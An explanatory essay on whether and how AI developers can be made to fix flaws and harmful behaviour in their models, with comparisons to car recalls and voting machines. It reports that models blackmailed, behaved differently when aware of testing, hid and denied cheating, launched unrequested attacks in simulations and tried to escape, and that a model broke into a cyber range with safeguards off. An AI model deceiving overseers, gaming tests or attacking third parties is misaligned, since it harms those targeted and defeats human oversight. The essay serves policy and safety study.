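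GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026). Its median run took about 15 hours and cost $168. The older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, at a median cost of $429, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the caveats. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and turned off one of Windows' main protections, and nobody was watching the network for intruders. A router misconfiguration also let the models reach protected services more easily than AISI had intended.

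Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the result didn't prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but he called it a significant step up and told organisations to reassess their resilience. The NCSC advised them to take outdated systems offline and to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date. Haigh acknowledged that the advice wasn't new but said it was now more urgent.

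OpenAI can restrict who uses such abilities through its own service, but it can't secure other companies' networks. Each organisation has to secure its own and pay for the work, as each utility had to protect its own breakers. The NCSC's advice is voluntary, as the 2007 advisory on Aurora was.

### Who can compel a developer to act?

The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It can demand documents and test a model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can also ask the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

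Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can investigate a model even if no one has been hurt. It can do so after a panel of independent scientists alerts it to a suspected concrete risk across the EU. A convincing staged test could plausibly start that process, much as Miller and Valasek's report reached NHTSA.

However, the Act largely excludes research and testing on models not yet on the market, so it's unclear how far the powers would apply to an experimental model that escaped during an internal test. The Commission has also had little time to show how willing it is to use them, and such powers can go unused for a long time, as the FDA's power to order recalls did for more than thirty years.

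American states have mostly chosen to require disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. The law excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it, so a developer that finds this behaviour in a staged test doesn't have to report it as an incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires incident reports. Neither law works like a vehicle recall, which requires the manufacturer to fix the defect.

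The White House accord of 29 September 2026, signed by Trump and six companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, has no legal force. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for each company. AISI cannot order a fix either, and in its posts it describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary.

A legal power would help less here than it did with the Jeep, for which a tested update already existed. If the Commission decided a model was too likely to attack third parties, it could have the model withdrawn, but it couldn't order a repair that nobody knows how to make.

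### The earlier conditions, one at a time

| Condition | Flaw in an AI product, such as EchoLeak | Harmful behaviour, such as unrequested attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Is a tested remedy ready? | Usually, for the particular exploit | No complete one; training, monitoring and restrictions reduce the risk |
| Can one organisation apply it everywhere? | Yes, on its own servers | Yes for hosted models, no for downloaded ones |
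| Can someone compel the maker? | Rarely necessary | In the EU, since August 2026 |
| Does a publication date put pressure on the maker? | Yes, under coordinated disclosure | Seldom, because the tester is often the developer or depends on it for access |
| Does the public know the brand? | Yes | Yes |
| Can outsiders check the result? | Often | Only with similar access, and the rates change with the set-up |

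AI developers can also stop a release more easily than carmakers can, because an older model is always available. OpenAI's customers could go on using GPT-6 Astra while the company withheld GPT-6.1, much as Californians could vote on paper when Debra Bowen restricted touch-screens. But GPT-6 Astra was a worse substitute than paper, because paper ballots removed the flaw, whereas GPT-6 Astra had performed worst in AISI's simulation.

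Downloadable models are the AI equivalent of an installed base. Once copies are on other people's computers, a developer can't update or withdraw them, so safeguards have to go in before release, and they may not last. In October 2026 AISI reported on one such safeguard, removing dangerous material from the training data of models that design proteins. It worked, but it might not survive further training by someone who wanted to restore the ability.

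Publication dates matter less than they did for the Jeep, because outside testers of the leading AI models usually depend on the developer for access and have weak legal protection if they test without permission. By September 2025, AISI and the NCSC were exploring how to adapt coordinated disclosure to AI safeguards.

### How many clean runs are enough?

The port in the Jeep's radio was either open or closed. An AI model may behave well 99 times and badly the next time, so one clean run says little. If a test finds no failures at all, statisticians have a rough rule for how high the true rate could still be:

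highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 / number of clean runs

A hundred clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3 per cent. Rare failures also add up when millions of people use the same model. The 34 serious flags that OpenAI counted were about 6 in every 10,000 tasks, so a service that handled a million similar tasks a day would produce around 600 such flags daily.

The rule also assumes that a model behaves the same way in testing as in use. A Jeep's brakes work the same way whether or not anyone is testing them, but Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far less often when it wrote that it was in a test. AISI found a related difficulty with cheating, which it defines as taking a forbidden or out-of-scope action to complete a task. Every model it checked tried to cheat, often without mentioning it in its written reasoning. The models also didn't reliably admit it when asked.

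OpenAI accepted part of this six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), when it added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

### When the developer runs the test

Halperin, Miller and Bowen's teams didn't work for the companies whose products they broke. Many of the best-known AI demonstrations come from the models' developers, who have conflicting incentives because they can keep embarrassing results private but can also benefit from publicity about how powerful their models are. Developers know things that outsiders can't easily learn, such as whether a model trained on scenarios like those in the test. A model that has practised on a scenario can pass the test without having changed much elsewhere. OpenAI's addition to the system card, for example, clarified which evaluations its staff had built after training and how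 one of them related to the Hugging Face incident.

Outside checks are growing, but they have limits. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes a pilot review in which METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't verified this.

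Outside tests don't always find problems. Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research when working as coding assistants, and confirmed no instance of it (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). Two of the models often refused to take part in some of the research. The study got much less attention than the blackmail scenarios, a selection bias that also makes famous hacks look typical.

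### Fixing the next model

The newest Jeeps were safer than the recalled ones because FCA US corrected the design and kept the correction. A new AI model comes from a new round of training, which doesn't necessarily preserve the old model's good behaviour. In AISI's simulations, the rate of completed attacks rose from zero to 6.3 and then 29.2 per cent over three successive OpenAI models, even though the last did better on many of the company's own safety tests.

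People who worry about AI hazards usually claim that a more capable model with the same tendencies as GPT-6 Astra might cause a disaster, not that GPT-6 Astra itself will. A developer can accept the test result and still dispute that claim, since nobody can test the future model yet. AISI said that its method, which starts from past incidents, was useful for finding related failures, but that spotting failures no earlier model had shown remained an "urgent and open technical question".

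*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI's training suppressed particular behaviours without removing their cause. Its evidence is that Astra's most serious flags were about half as common as Sol's, while the milder ones were almost exactly as common. The post says this pattern is hard to explain in any other way. That is too strong, because a company might reasonably have concentrated on the worst behaviour first. Mowshowitz argued, about GPT-6.2, that a similar score on the same tests means losing ground, because newer models face harder tasks and are better at recognising tests.

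### Do staged tests work as warnings?

In *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2023), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and three colleagues proposed creating small, controlled examples of dangerous AI behaviour in the laboratory, much as biologists study disease in mice, partly because concrete examples could help companies and governments agree on what to do. AISI defends its work in similar terms, saying it aims to bring out such behaviour under controlled conditions before more capable models are widely used.

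Some of the sharpest criticism came from inside AISI. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compared research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. They thought both fields had relied too much on anecdotes and been too quick to see human traits in their subjects. They asked for clearer theories and better control conditions, which would make demonstrations more convincing to sceptics. AISI's September test went some way towards this by running three models through the same scenarios and then changing the instructions.

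Simon Willison, a programmer who writes widely about AI, was unimpressed that AISI's agents had reached real targets. He found it "entirely unsurprising" that they attacked, since AISI had given them internet access and turned off the classifiers. Makers of voting machines had raised the same kind of objection in California. Matt Blaze answered that outside safeguards were providing nearly all the protection. That applies to AI too, but OpenAI runs its own classifiers, while the voting safeguards depended on thousands of poll workers using them properly.

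In *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?* (2024), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argued that even a company that caught its model trying to escape might well keep using it. Colleagues would say that it was one strange case, that stopping was expensive and that competitors would carry on. In 2026 OpenAI did better than he had feared. It stopped training twice and gave up a release. But the August pause lasted only two weeks, and the autumn pause ended on 1 October, less than two weeks after the incident that led to it. GPT-6 Astra, which had gone on sale in September, stayed on sale in the meantime.
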